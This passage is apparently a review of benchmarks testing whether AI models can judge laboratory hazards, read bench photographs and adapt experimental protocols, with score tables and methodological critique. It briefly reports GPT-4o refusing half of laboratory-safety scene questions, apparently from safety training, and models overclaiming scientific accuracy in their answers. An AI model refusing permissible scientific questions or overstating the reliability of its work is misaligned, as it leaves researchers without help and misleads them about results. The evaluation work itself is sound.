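None of these successes shows that a model can judge safety. At Ginkgo, the software checked each plate's layout, the volumes and whether the ingredients were available. People had settled most of the safety questions before GPT-5 designed anything, by approving the list of ingredients and writing the steps that the robots followed. GPT-5 could have achieved the same saving without knowing anything about laboratory hazards.

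The unit-conversion error involved a few thousandths of a millilitre of sugar solution, so it only wasted a plate. The same error in a plan for a reaction that gives off heat could injure someone, even though the model's reasoning would be no worse. People had chosen an experiment in which mistakes would do little harm, so a low error rate there doesn't show that a model is safe to use in a dangerous one.

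The LabOS examples are also mistakes that ruin an experiment, such as contamination or the wrong waiting time. Noticing these is useful and may draw on some of the same skills as noticing danger, but the published tests don't measure the two separately. ChemCrow did include safety controls among its uses, but that doesn't show whether such tools improve a model's safety scores.

This gap will matter more as access widens. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers, from $39 per run. Its chief executive, Jason Kelly, told Michigan Public that he expects everyday people to ask scientific questions this way. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, warned in the same story that AI could let people with little or no training run experiments with questionable goals. The argument for supervised use depends on a competent scientist checking the work, so the company running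 the laboratory has to do this if the customer can't.

### Failures that go unreported

Most of these reports come from people with a stake in the product. The Ginkgo paper was written entirely by current or former employees of Ginkgo or OpenAI, and the two companies paid for the work. Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, says it developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Sisson points out that this is a company case study, not an independent benchmark. Developers often know their systems best, and the Ginkgo team disclosed its flawed plates and the work its staff did. But developers also choose which projects to publish, and they have little reason to publicize those in which their models found nothing.

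Outside scrutiny can change the picture. The A-Lab team corrected its claims after outside researchers had questioned them.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-5's designs failed the software check. They had it generate twice as many designs as they needed because some failed, so if each round still met its target, the share that failed could be anything up to about half. The error rate of less than 1% applies only to designs that had passed the check and gone to the robots. That figure is more useful for a laboratory with the same software, but a laboratory that planned to follow GPT-5's designs without such a check would need the failure rate before filtering, which could be far higher.

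The Ginkgo report also gives no safety record. It mentions no accidents, but it doesn't state that staff checked for accidents and near misses and found none. Even a clean record would be little evidence about rare events. By a common statistical rule, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 480 plates that is 0.6%, or one accident in every 160 plates, which no laboratory would accept if the accidents could injure people.

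## Whether recognising equipment means judging a scene correctly

Two benchmarks suggest that a model that can name every object in a photograph may still misjudge whether the setup is safe. For example, a model can recognise a centrifuge, a machine that spins tubes at high speed, without noticing that someone has loaded all the tubes on one side, which makes it unsafe to switch on.

### Equipment and safety scenes in MaCBench

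Alampara and colleagues obtained their crystal-structure results with MaCBench, a benchmark they posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025. It contains 779 multiple-choice questions and 374 questions with numerical answers. Each question comes with an image, and the team built and photographed some of the laboratory setups. They tested four models, all from 2024.

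On average, the models named laboratory equipment correctly 77% of the time, but their accuracy was 46% when they had to reason about laboratory scenes, for example by comparing the hazards of two similar setups. An early workshop paper, *MaCBench* (2024), had already described a "disconnect between object recognition and contextual understanding" in safety scenarios.

The preprint's appendices give the details needed to interpret those averages. They also include a third task, in which the model judges the safety of a single scene. Scores are percentages.

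| Task | Questions | Random baseline | Average of the four models | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name equipment | 25 | 27 | 77 | 53 | 87 | 84 | 84 |
| Compare the safety of two setups | 17 | 19 | 46 | 47 | 47 | 41 | 49 |
| Judge the safety of one scene | 38 | 11 | 33 | 24 | 25 | 55 | 28 |

The best model got about one in eight equipment identification questions wrong, and Llama got nearly half wrong, so the description "near-perfect" in the paper's abstract is generous.

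The models scored 77% on equipment questions and 46% on questions comparing setups, but the 31-point gap needs adjusting because guessing would earn more on the equipment questions. Alampara and colleagues subtract the random baseline from each score, which leaves 50 points for equipment and 27 for comparing setups, a gap of 23. Another common method then divides each result by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. This gives 68% for equipment and 33% for comparing setups, a gap of 35 points. The models do worse on scenes with either method, but the size of the gap depends on the formula.

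Seventeen questions is also very few. A model that gets eight right could plausibly have a true accuracy on such questions of anywhere from about 26% to 69%. The team reports margins of error of no more than four points for these tasks, but these come from asking the same questions five times, so they mainly measure how consistent the models are, not how much the scores would change with different photographs. Together, the two safety tasks have 55 questions and an average score of 37%, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of questions.

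The most direct evidence comes from Llama, which was more than 30 points worse than the other models at naming equipment but did as well as they did at comparing setups. In this sample, the models that were much better at naming equipment were not visibly better at judging setups, but four models and 17 questions are too few to settle whether the two skills are linked.

Alampara and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to answer half of the questions about the safety of a single scene, compared with 5% of the equipment questions. They suspect that its safety training triggered the refusals. When they added an instruction describing the model as a scientific assistant in a laboratory, its score on those scenes rose from 25% to 45%. A refusal scores zero, as a wrong answer does, but it is much less dangerous because the researcher knows that the bench hasn't been checked. Refusals can't explain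 the whole gap between equipment and safety scores, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every safety question and still scored only 28% on single scenes.

### Changing one thing at a time

Naming a flask and comparing two benches differ in many ways, so the gap in performance between them doesn't show what goes wrong. Alampara and colleagues therefore ran controlled comparisons, changing one feature of a task and keeping the rest as similar as possible.

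The clearest comparison is between two tasks that use X-ray diffraction patterns, graphs whose peaks help to identify a crystal. The models found the highest peak 74% of the time but put the three highest peaks in the right order only 28% of the time. Both tasks had 20 questions and a random baseline of 23%, so their scores are much easier to compare than those for equipment and scenes. The researchers take the gap as evidence that models struggle to chain several steps together.

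When the models received the same information as text, all four found the highest peak every time. About two thirds of that improvement came from Llama, which had scored only 30% from the pictures. Accuracy in ranking the peaks improved much less, to about 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Difficulty reading the pictures can therefore explain most of the errors in finding the highest peak but few of those in ranking three peaks.

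Changing the wording had less predictable effects. One set of questions showed curves of how much gas a material takes up and asked the models to order the materials by how strongly they hold the gas. Removing the scientific terms from these questions raised the average score from 60% to 87%. On another set, which asked the models to compare how much gas the materials could hold, removing the terms lowered the average from 87% to 69%. Replacing the word "image" with "figure" or "plot" could considerably change Gemini 1.5 Pro's numerical answers. A laboratory that tests a model with one phrasing may see different results when its staff ask in their own words.

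Most of these comparisons used graphs, tables and crystals, so their results may not apply to a cluttered bench. The exception added guidance about safety rules and good practice to the single-scene task. The average score rose only from 33% to 35%, with two models improving and two getting worse.

### Perception, reasoning and planning in LABSHIELD

LABSHIELD, the robot safety benchmark by Sun and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on more realistic images. A robot with four cameras on its head, torso and wrists recorded scenes at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The benchmark has 164 tasks, each pairing a scene with an instruction, and 1,439 accompanying multiple-choice questions.

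In the second part of the test, the model chooses from fixed lists the unsafe factors it can see and the kinds of hazard they create, then rates the risk and writes a plan. Perception, reasoning and planning each get a separate score, and the overall safety score is the unweighted average of ten measures.

GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on the multiple-choice part and had a safety score of 53.7 on the second part, the highest of any model. People with relevant training scored 92.0% on multiple choice and 87.3 on safety. The two parts use different scales, so GPT-5.2's 23-point drop means little by itself, but people dropped only 5 points, which suggests that the second part is especially hard for models.

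GPT-5.2's main weakness was choosing too many factors. It found 70% of the unsafe factors in the reference answers, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, but 58% of the factors it chose were not in those answers. A laboratory moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would therefore miss far fewer hazards but still have many false alarms to sort through. The overall score rose only from 41.7 to 53.7, so it doesn't reflect most of that improvement.

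#### How often models underrate serious risks

The benchmark has four risk levels. Level 0 is harmless, and level 1 calls for ordinary care. At level 2 the instruction is acceptable but something in the scene is wrong, such as broken glass or an unsealed bottle, so the robot should stop and raise the alarm. At level 3 the scene is normal but the instruction breaks a safety rule, so the robot should refuse.

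GPT-5.2 underrated 33% of the tasks at the top two levels, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 46% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3. The small GPT-5 mini did best of these at 14%, while several small open models underrated nearly everything.

Some of these errors matter less than others, since a robot that mistakes level 3 for level 2 still stops, so the actions the models chose are more informative. GPT-4o refused 88% of the dangerous instructions at level 3 but stopped and raised the alarm in only 43% of the dangerous scenes at level 2. Claude 4 Sonnet's rates were 83% and 54%. Both models were much better at catching a danger stated in words than one they had to find in a picture. The percentages imply only 28 tasks at level 2, but the difference is large for both models.

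A researcher who uses a model to check for hazards has a good chance of getting a warning when describing a risky plan in writing, but may get none when uploading a photograph of a bench with an open bottle on it.

#### Whether one format predicts the other

Sun and colleagues concluded against multiple choice because average scores fell by 32 points and because GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet tied. They did not calculate a correlation between the two formats. They plotted a relationship only within the second format, where models that identified more hazards also rated serious risks more accurately.

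Their full results give both scores for 32 models, which is enough to work out the missing figure. The ordinary correlation is about 0.5, held down by two models with exceptionally low multiple-choice scores. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, is about 0.8. Multiple choice therefore did a fair job of ordering a field that ran from small open models to GPT-5.2. (The 32 include several versions of the same models, so they are not fully independent.)

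Multiple-choice results predicted safety scores only weakly in the middle range, and the two rankings also differed at the top. The model o3 had the best multiple-choice result, at 78.5%, but its safety score of 48.5 was lower than those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini.

### Robots that finish the job unsafely

Even a correct judgement doesn't guarantee that a robot will move safely. *SafeLab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 64 simulated tasks to test five policies, the programs that decide a robot's movements. Small errors of position, force or tilt can make a robot spill some liquid while delivering it to the right container. SafeLab's safe success rate excludes such deliveries, which an ordinary success rate would count as successes.

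The safe success rate was more than 30 percentage points below the ordinary success rate in all three areas tested, which were handling liquids, operating instruments and rearranging glassware. The researchers then trained a small add-on to correct the movements without changing the original policies, and safe success rose by 33 to 43 points. They also replayed 50 movement sequences on a physical robot, and the outcome matched the simulation's safety classification in 86% of them. That is good agreement for comparing policies, but a laboratory would want to know how many of the seven mismatches were spills that the simulation had classified as safe.

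SafeLab measures movement, so it can't test whether a model understands a scene. But its results show that people running a self-driving laboratory should not judge its safety by the share of tasks it completes.

### Why scenes are harder

At least four things could explain the low scores on scenes: harsher marking, missing knowledge, poor visual perception and poor reasoning. They call for different remedies. For instance, a marking problem calls for a better test, while a model with poor visual perception might do well if a person described the scene to it.

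MaCBench's marking explains part of the gap. An answer earns credit only if it matches the key exactly, and at least one scene question asks which of several statements about a picture are true. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole question right only 52% of the time. A model that is equally good at naming equipment and judging scenes could therefore still show a large gap.

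LABSHIELD's labels pose a similar problem because some of them overlap. "Reagent spill risk" and "spill contamination hazards" are separate entries, so a test-taker could reasonably choose the wrong one. The reference answers may also contain mistakes. In two of the five examples that Sun and colleagues print, the plans appear to be swapped. The reference plan for lifting a measuring cylinder off a rack is to refuse, and the plan for shaking an old bottle of an explosive chemical is to pick up a cylinder carefully. The high human scores suggest that such errors are uncommon in the full dataset, unless the people taking the test had learned its conventions.

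The least supported explanation is that the models lack knowledge. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89% of LABSHIELD's multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, and extra safety guidance barely helped the models in MaCBench. However, removing the explicit safety rules from LABSHIELD's instructions made GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet noticeably less safe, which may mean that models need reminders to apply rules they have already learned.

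The evidence for poor visual perception is stronger. On LABSHIELD's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 identified objects correctly 75% of the time but their state, such as whether a cap was secure, only 62% of the time. Hazards often depend on an object's state, so a model can name everything on a bench and still miss a loose cap. Sharper images helped models recognise warning symbols and glassware. Attention maps also showed that the models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent containers, which is a serious weakness because much laboratory equipment is glass.

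These comparisons don't measure only how well the models interpret images. Some of the cause-and-effect questions name the chemical and ask what would happen if someone shook it, so a model could answer them without looking at the picture. A better test presents the same scene both as an image and as text. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,207 computer-generated images based on 362 written scenarios. The text version lists the objects, their condition and how they relate to one another.

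All seven models did better with the text. The small open model LLaVA-NeXT 7B is an extreme case. From images alone it never correctly flagged a dangerous scene, so its F1 score was 0. (F1 combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) With the text it scored 0.72, or 0.54 without labels such as "flammable" in the descriptions. Adding the image to the unlabelled text lowered its score to 0.11, so the image made it worse at using the facts in the text. The problem varies widely between models, and another model scored 0.68 from images alone.

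Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that models can reason about safety but struggle to extract the relations between objects from an image. However, their text descriptions contain only the key objects, so the writer has already decided what matters in the scene, which is much of a safety inspector's job. A model that fails on the image may therefore have missed a bottle, or seen it without realising that it deserves attention. Real photographs also contain far more irrelevant detail than the descriptions do.

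Jablonka told the University of Jena that models' spatial perception, and their ability to integrate different types of information, "must be fundamentally improved" before researchers can rely on them. The peak-ranking results support the point about integrating information, since models failed to put three peaks in order even when given the numbers. But the four models tested are two years old, and a current model should be able to rank three numbers.

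*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 756 questions drawn from real laboratory records in organic synthesis and materials science. For each question, the model receives evidence, such as a photograph or an instrument reading, and must work out the state of the experiment, the cause of a problem or what to do next. Two models marked the answers against rubrics written by experts. On a sample of answers from the leading model, their average marks were within 1.4 points of human experts' marks in every category.

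Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%. Li and colleagues also gave 100 of the questions to five PhD-level researchers and five undergraduates. The PhD group averaged 45.9% and the undergraduates 31.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% on the same questions. A score below 50% can therefore reflect hard questions rather than an inability to judge a scene. The only baseline in MaCBench is guessing, so its 46% for comparing setups could be poor or respectable by a chemist's standards.

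The models were clearly using the pictures. When the researchers swapped in images from other questions of the same kind, the average score across eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. Among the three leading models, the most common errors were misreading the evidence and making decisions that conflicted with it. Models from 2026 therefore still have trouble both seeing and reasoning, and better cameras or clearer photographs would address only the trouble with seeing.

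Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched five PhD researchers on LabOPBench, but that benchmark tests experimental judgement more than hazard checking, so the result doesn't mean the model would match them at a safety inspection. On LABSHIELD, which tests hazard checking, trained people scored more than 30 points higher than every model. That comparison used models released up to late 2025, and no published LABSHIELD results yet cover the 2026 models.

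## Whether models can plan and adapt real protocols

A protocol describes work that can last for days, whereas a photograph of a laboratory bench shows only one moment. A choice made on the first day may spoil a measurement on the last, so a scientist has to know what the later steps rely on before changing an earlier one.

Suppose a biologist has a published protocol that stains cells with a green dye, but the laboratory has only a red one. A model that rewrites only the line about the dye has followed the request, but the experiment may fail. The microscope may need a different filter, and if the protocol already uses red to mark something else, nobody will be able to tell the two signals apart. The biologist also needs new control samples, because cells glow slightly on their own and the amount depends on the colour. Even if everything works, the brightness of the new images won't be directly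 comparable with that of the old green ones.

Scientists routinely make changes like this. Singhal explains in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that they usually get a published protocol to work in their own laboratory by trial and error, adjusting it for their instruments, substituting reagents they already have, and tuning times and concentrations. Singhal is president of Benchling, whose online platform biologists use for laboratory work. In 2026 the company published a test of how well models handle the same changes.

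### Tests with a planted mistake

Earlier tests asked models to find a fault in a protocol. An expert took a working protocol, introduced an error that would ruin the result, and asked the model what went wrong. The answers were easier to grade than changes to a protocol because the expert already knew what the error was.

ProtocolQA, part of the 2024 LAB-Bench collection of biology tests, used this method with multiple-choice answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test was very difficult for models at first and that OpenAI later made a free-text version. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes two other tests of this kind. In Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024), the model has to identify the step responsible for a planted critical mistake. In OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench (2025), the model has to find and correct the error in scenarios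 that experts created.

A question about a planted mistake gives the model a large hint, because it implies that something is wrong. A researcher who asks a model to check a plan doesn't know whether it contains a mistake. If every protocol in a test has a fault, the test can't measure how often a model would object to a sound one. LABBench2's troubleshooting questions also include an instruction to return only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This makes the marking fairer, but it hides a tendency that would waste a real user's time.

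### Scores that developers report

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported percentage scores on two tests with molecular biology protocols. In the troubleshooting test, the model must detect and fix errors. In the "understanding" test, which Benchling created, it must extend an online protocol in new directions.

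| Model | Troubleshooting | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.2 | 77.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | 63.9 |

The tests rank the models differently. Claude Opus 5 was best at extending protocols but fourth at fixing them. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.4, but six models are too few to show whether the skills are related. The two skills may also improve at different speeds. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on understanding but less than 2 points higher on troubleshooting. A laboratory that wants help adapting protocols would learn little from a troubleshooting score.

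Anthropic gives no human score for either test, so readers cannot tell whether a competent biologist would score above or below 70%. The company also ran the tests itself, including those on its rivals' models, although it gave those models at least as much network access as its own.

Ordinary users may get less help than the top scores suggest. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. The version on general release, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards that block requests in high-risk areas of biology.

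### More realistic questions in LABBench2

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 biology research tasks, 125 of which ask the model to troubleshoot a protocol. These protocols are longer and more complex than those in the original test, and the model has to write its answer instead of choosing one. In some cases it must find the error in the published form of the protocol, such as a PDF. A few of the protocols came from experts' unpublished work, so a model can't have memorised them from the literature.

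Laurent and colleagues compared the two collections on the kinds of task that both cover. Every model they tested did worse on the newer one, with "differences in accuracy ranging from -26% to -46%". They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If a model had scored 80% on the old test, a fall of 26 percentage points would take it to 54%, and a relative fall of 26% would take it to about 59%. Percentage points are the more natural reading, because a difference between two accuracies normally means one subtracted from the other.

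The range covers all the shared kinds of task, including literature searches and database queries, not just protocol troubleshooting. The largest falls came when models had to find the right source and then the right part of a long document, so the upper end of the range probably reflects search ability more than laboratory judgement.

The fall also does not isolate the effect of realism, because the team wrote mostly new questions, made them harder and removed the answer options, so models could no longer earn marks by guessing. The result is still a reason for caution about older scores. Models had already passed the human score on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, which are about building pieces of DNA, though the human testing had known weaknesses. Those scores were far from enough to show that models could plan cloning experiments better than a laboratory's staff.

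### Changes that scientists really made

BenchBench-Protocol is meant to capture the changes that scientists make to protocols in practice, often for mundane reasons such as an instrument being booked or a reagent running out. Experts who write test questions tend to choose scientifically interesting problems instead. Benchling based the questions on differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had modified on its platform. Each question has a rubric that includes the later steps the change affects.

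At least two reviewers checked each question. All had a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years' experience as scientists. The team kept only questions that the reviewers rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality. That left 149 questions from 96 protocols, mostly in protein work, cell culture, molecular biology, imaging, sequencing and microbiology.

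The model receives the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would ask it. It can search the internet, and it writes one answer with its reasons.

#### How the rubric score works

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, marks the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each point in the rubric, where 1 means partial credit. Each mark is multiplied by the point's weight. The score is the total of these weighted marks divided by the maximum possible total, which is twice the sum of the weights.

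A made-up rubric for the dye swap might have three items, each marked from 0 to 2: choosing a suitable microscope filter (weight 3), preparing new controls (weight 2) and recording the change (weight 1). One answer gets 2 for explaining the filter fully, 1 for mentioning controls without saying which ones, and 0 for leaving out the record. Its total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8 out of a maximum of 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12, or 67%.

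Another answer could describe the controls and the record perfectly but omit the filter. It would earn 6 of the 12 points, or 50%, although the biologist might see nothing through the microscope. A rubric score measures how much of a good answer the model produced on average. Because one omission can ruin an experiment even when the rest of the answer is good, the score doesn't show how many answers were usable.

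#### Scores for one attempt and for ten

Nine models answered every question ten times, each at its highest available reasoning setting. The middle column gives the average score in percent. The last column gives the average when only the best of the ten answers to each question counts.

| Model | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 |
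| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 | 52.7 |
| Inkling | 39.4 | 54.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 5's lead is too large to be explained by which protocols the team happened to choose. The 95% confidence interval for its average score is 56.8% to 61.5%. The model scored between 56% and 64% in each of the nine areas of biology, so a laboratory could not safely relax its checks in any of them.

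Some of the score gaps lower in the ranking have little to do with biology, because wrongly formatted answers and refusals both scored zero. GLM 5.2's formatting was unusable in 12% of its attempts, and it averaged about 42% on the rest. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7% of the requests. If only valid answers counted, Kimi K3 would score slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The best-of-ten column matters because a scientist can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Even with the best of ten answers, Claude Opus 5 earned only about three quarters of the credit. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because picking the best answer each time requires the rubric, which a scientist wouldn't have. Someone who picked an answer at random would score 59% on average. But a scientist who combined the good points of several answers might do better than any single answer.

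Kimi K3 improved more than GPT-5.6 Sol with repeated attempts and overtook it. Kimi K3's answers varied more, with more weak ones and more nearly complete ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed the protocol's exact constraints more closely. Consistency may matter more than an occasional excellent answer to a researcher who plans to ask once and act on the reply.

#### Results by kind of task

Sivakumar and colleagues sorted the tasks by the skill that carried the most weight in the rubric.

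| Main skill | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan audit | 38 | Find what is missing, out of order or unsupported in a plan |
| Interpretation | 35 | Decide what a measurement or result supports or rules out |
| Troubleshooting | 29 | Find the likely causes of a failure and a way to fix it or tell them apart |
| Recordkeeping | 23 | State what to document so that others can interpret or repeat the work |
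| Specifying or adapting a procedure | 14 | Write out the steps for a new goal, sample, scale or reagent |
| Calculation | 6 | Work out a quantity correctly |
| Follow-up | 4 | Propose the next experiment and what it would establish |

All 149 tasks started as changes to a protocol, but writing the new steps earned the most marks in only 14 of them. In most of the others, the marks were mainly for checking a plan, interpreting a result or working out why something failed. This fits the dye example, where rewriting the line was easier than the rest of the task.

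Auditing a plan is the largest group and the closest to what a supervisor does before authorising an experiment. It differs from finding a planted mistake, such as a wrong temperature written in the protocol, because it can involve noticing something the plan omits. To spot a missing control, the model has to work out what the experiment is meant to establish and what else could explain the result.

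The models did comparatively well when they could reason from experimental evidence to a conclusion, and worse when the answer depended on an expert's judgment of the most likely cause or the best approach. Sivakumar and colleagues think this may explain the models' weaker results in troubleshooting and adaptation. In Singhal's examples of missing practical knowledge, models accepted a measurement without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible signs of impurity, and overlooked small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

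The rubrics may also explain the lower scores on questions about the "best" approach. Each rubric started from what one scientist did, but good scientists often solve the same problem in different ways. A model could therefore lose marks for a sensible alternative, most likely on these questions. The reviewers' job was to catch such cases, and Singhal says the company worked on separating sound reasoning from personal habit. Checking how well this worked would require other experts to answer the same questions, and Benchling did not test any.

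#### How much depends on the judge

The team had Claude Opus 5 re-mark the answers to 20 of the tasks. The two judges gave the same mark 81% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. However, Claude Opus 5 gave consistently higher marks, which raised the average score from 41.4% to 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference between the judges, but in their own figures the confidence interval for the increase excludes zero for every model.

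As a judge, Claude Opus 5 raised its own score the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 2.5 to 7.3 points for the other models. This may reflect bias towards its own answers, or it may have found merits in them that the other judge missed. Such bias can't explain why Claude Opus 5 leads the main results, because an OpenAI model marked those. The order of the nine models hardly changed between judges, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, and whether a model falls just above or below 60% means little.

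#### What the scores leave out

The team chose difficult tasks and warns that the scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most daily work. Claude Opus 5's score of 59% therefore doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary changes, which could be much higher.

The single-answer format probably also lowers the scores. In the dye example, a good colleague would first ask which filters the microscope has. A model limited to one answer must guess or cover every possibility. Sivakumar and colleagues expect that models might do better if they could ask clarifying questions.

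Without human scores, it is also hard to judge how bad 59% is. A low percentage can be misleading on its own, because even PhD-level researchers averaged only 46% on LabOPBench. Instead of human scores, Benchling relied on reviewers' opinion that the questions were answerable, but most biologists could still get such questions wrong.

Nobody carried out the plans to check whether high-scoring ones would work in the lab and low-scoring ones would fail. None of the seven kinds of task is hazard checking, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had noticed a new danger in the changed protocol. Benchling offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have something to learn from laboratory data.

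### Complete plans for building DNA

Benchling's second test addresses the concern about personal preference by running each plan in a simulator. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on molecular cloning, which here means building plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The systems were all newer than those in the first test except Kimi K3. In 50 of the 65 tasks, the model receives a description of the desired plasmid and a list of starting materials. It then writes a protocol in a special language, which the simulator runs.

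A protocol passes only if every operation is valid and the simulation ends with one isolated product that has exactly the right sequence. There is no partial credit, but any method that meets these conditions passes, even if it differs from the scientist's.

GPT-6 Astra passed these tasks 27.0% of the time, and the other systems passed 4.0% to 19.0% of the time. With the 15 design tasks included, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% and the others scored 8.6% to 22.2%.

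These percentages look much worse than those in BenchBench-Protocol, but all-or-nothing marking, like the exact-match marking in MaCBench, is far harsher. The failed protocols often contained a lot of correct work. In some, the model chose two primers (short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to be copied) that each matched the target sequence but couldn't work together in the same reaction. The basic difficulty of changing a protocol is that a choice that is correct on its own may not work with the rest of the protocol.

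Repeated attempts helped a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten tries. For these tasks, a simulator can reject the plans that don't work, whereas in BenchBench-Protocol a scientist has no reliable way to recognise the best of ten answers. A laboratory that knew the sequence it wanted and had similar software could generate many plans and keep one that passed. The simulator can't guarantee success with real DNA, but it should keep the laboratory from starting a plan that could not work.

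#### The missing control

In the other 15 tasks, which come from published studies, the model receives a scientific question and must design the DNA needed to answer it. In one task, a complete design needed five versions of a plasmid. The eight systems submitted 39 designs, of which 38 had the first four versions right, but none included the fifth, a control that rules out another explanation for the result. Several systems mentioned the effect this control would have measured, but treated it as common to all the versions and unnecessary to measure.

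GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes made the opposite error and designed more than the experiment needed. When a task asked for the smallest set of plasmids that would answer a question, both designed eight in every attempt, while most other systems submitted the four that were enough. An oversized design wastes time and materials, but a missing control is worse because the scientist may finish the experiment and believe the wrong explanation.

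Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the systems can usually make the individual changes to a DNA sequence but struggle to work out from the question everything the experiment needs. The evidence is good, because the individual steps worked in the simulator. The finding suggests giving a model assistant the list of controls instead of relying on it to produce one.

### Requests from real users

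Reviewers cleaned up Benchling's real-world questions before any models were tested, whereas K-Dense, a company that runs an online AI agent for scientists, used requests exactly as users sent them. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 user sessions and kept the 178 that all nine models completed. They gave each model the user's first message and any attached files. Many of the requests were vague, and none came with a reference answer.

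Three AI judges scored each result on eight measures without being told which model had produced it. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. No model reached 8 with all three judges. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges scored Claude Opus 5 highest.

All nine models scored lower on scientific accuracy than on communication, with averages of 6.22 and 7.33 respectively. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges flagged in 31.4% of their assessments. If the judges are right, the answers are written better than their science deserves, and Messeri and Crockett expect misplaced trust in that situation.

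K-Bench covers many kinds of scientific work, including data analysis and literature reviews, so it can't show how well models adapt protocols. It has no human baseline. The models ran without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense gives its own agent, so the scores don't measure the performance its customers get. The gap between accuracy and communication scores is more credible, because the same judges scored both on the same pieces of work.

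### The shortage of evidence from chemistry

Most tests of protocol planning come from biology. BenchBench-Protocol has one task on chemical synthesis, and only 17 of the 178 requests in K-Bench concern chemistry, drugs or materials. LifeSciBench, another test from 2026 with expert-written questions and rubrics, includes protocol design and optimisation in one of its seven areas of work, but it also covers only the life sciences.

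Brueckner and colleagues name ChemReason-Bench (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as the counterpart for experimental chemistry. A poorly adapted protocol that would only ruin a biologist's images for the day could injure a chemist whose reaction gives off heat. A cell biology score is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a synthesis plan needs.

### Protocols that models improved by experiment

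Scientists usually adapt a protocol by learning from failed experiments, but written tests give a model no chance to do this. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 could learn from laboratory results as it proposed changes to a cloning protocol over several rounds of experiments. Its changes raised the protocol's efficiency 79-fold, partly by introducing a mechanism that OpenAI considers novel.

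The prompts stayed the same throughout, and nobody guided the model's choices. OpenAI says this helped show that GPT-5 could come up with new ideas without human direction. This setup also kept the model exploring when refining its earlier findings might have worked better, so a scientist working with it could probably have obtained a larger gain.

This result is stronger evidence of usefulness than any rubric score because the improvement happened in real samples. But it comes from one simple experimental system, where the only consequence of a bad suggestion was a failed round. The 79-fold figure is the best result after repeated testing. A researcher trying only one of the model's suggestions would need to know how often its changes helped and how often they made things worse.

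## What happened when people used models in a physical laboratory

Few published trials have compared people doing laboratory work with and without a model. Those trials tested beginners, and most were very small or short.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest of these studies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

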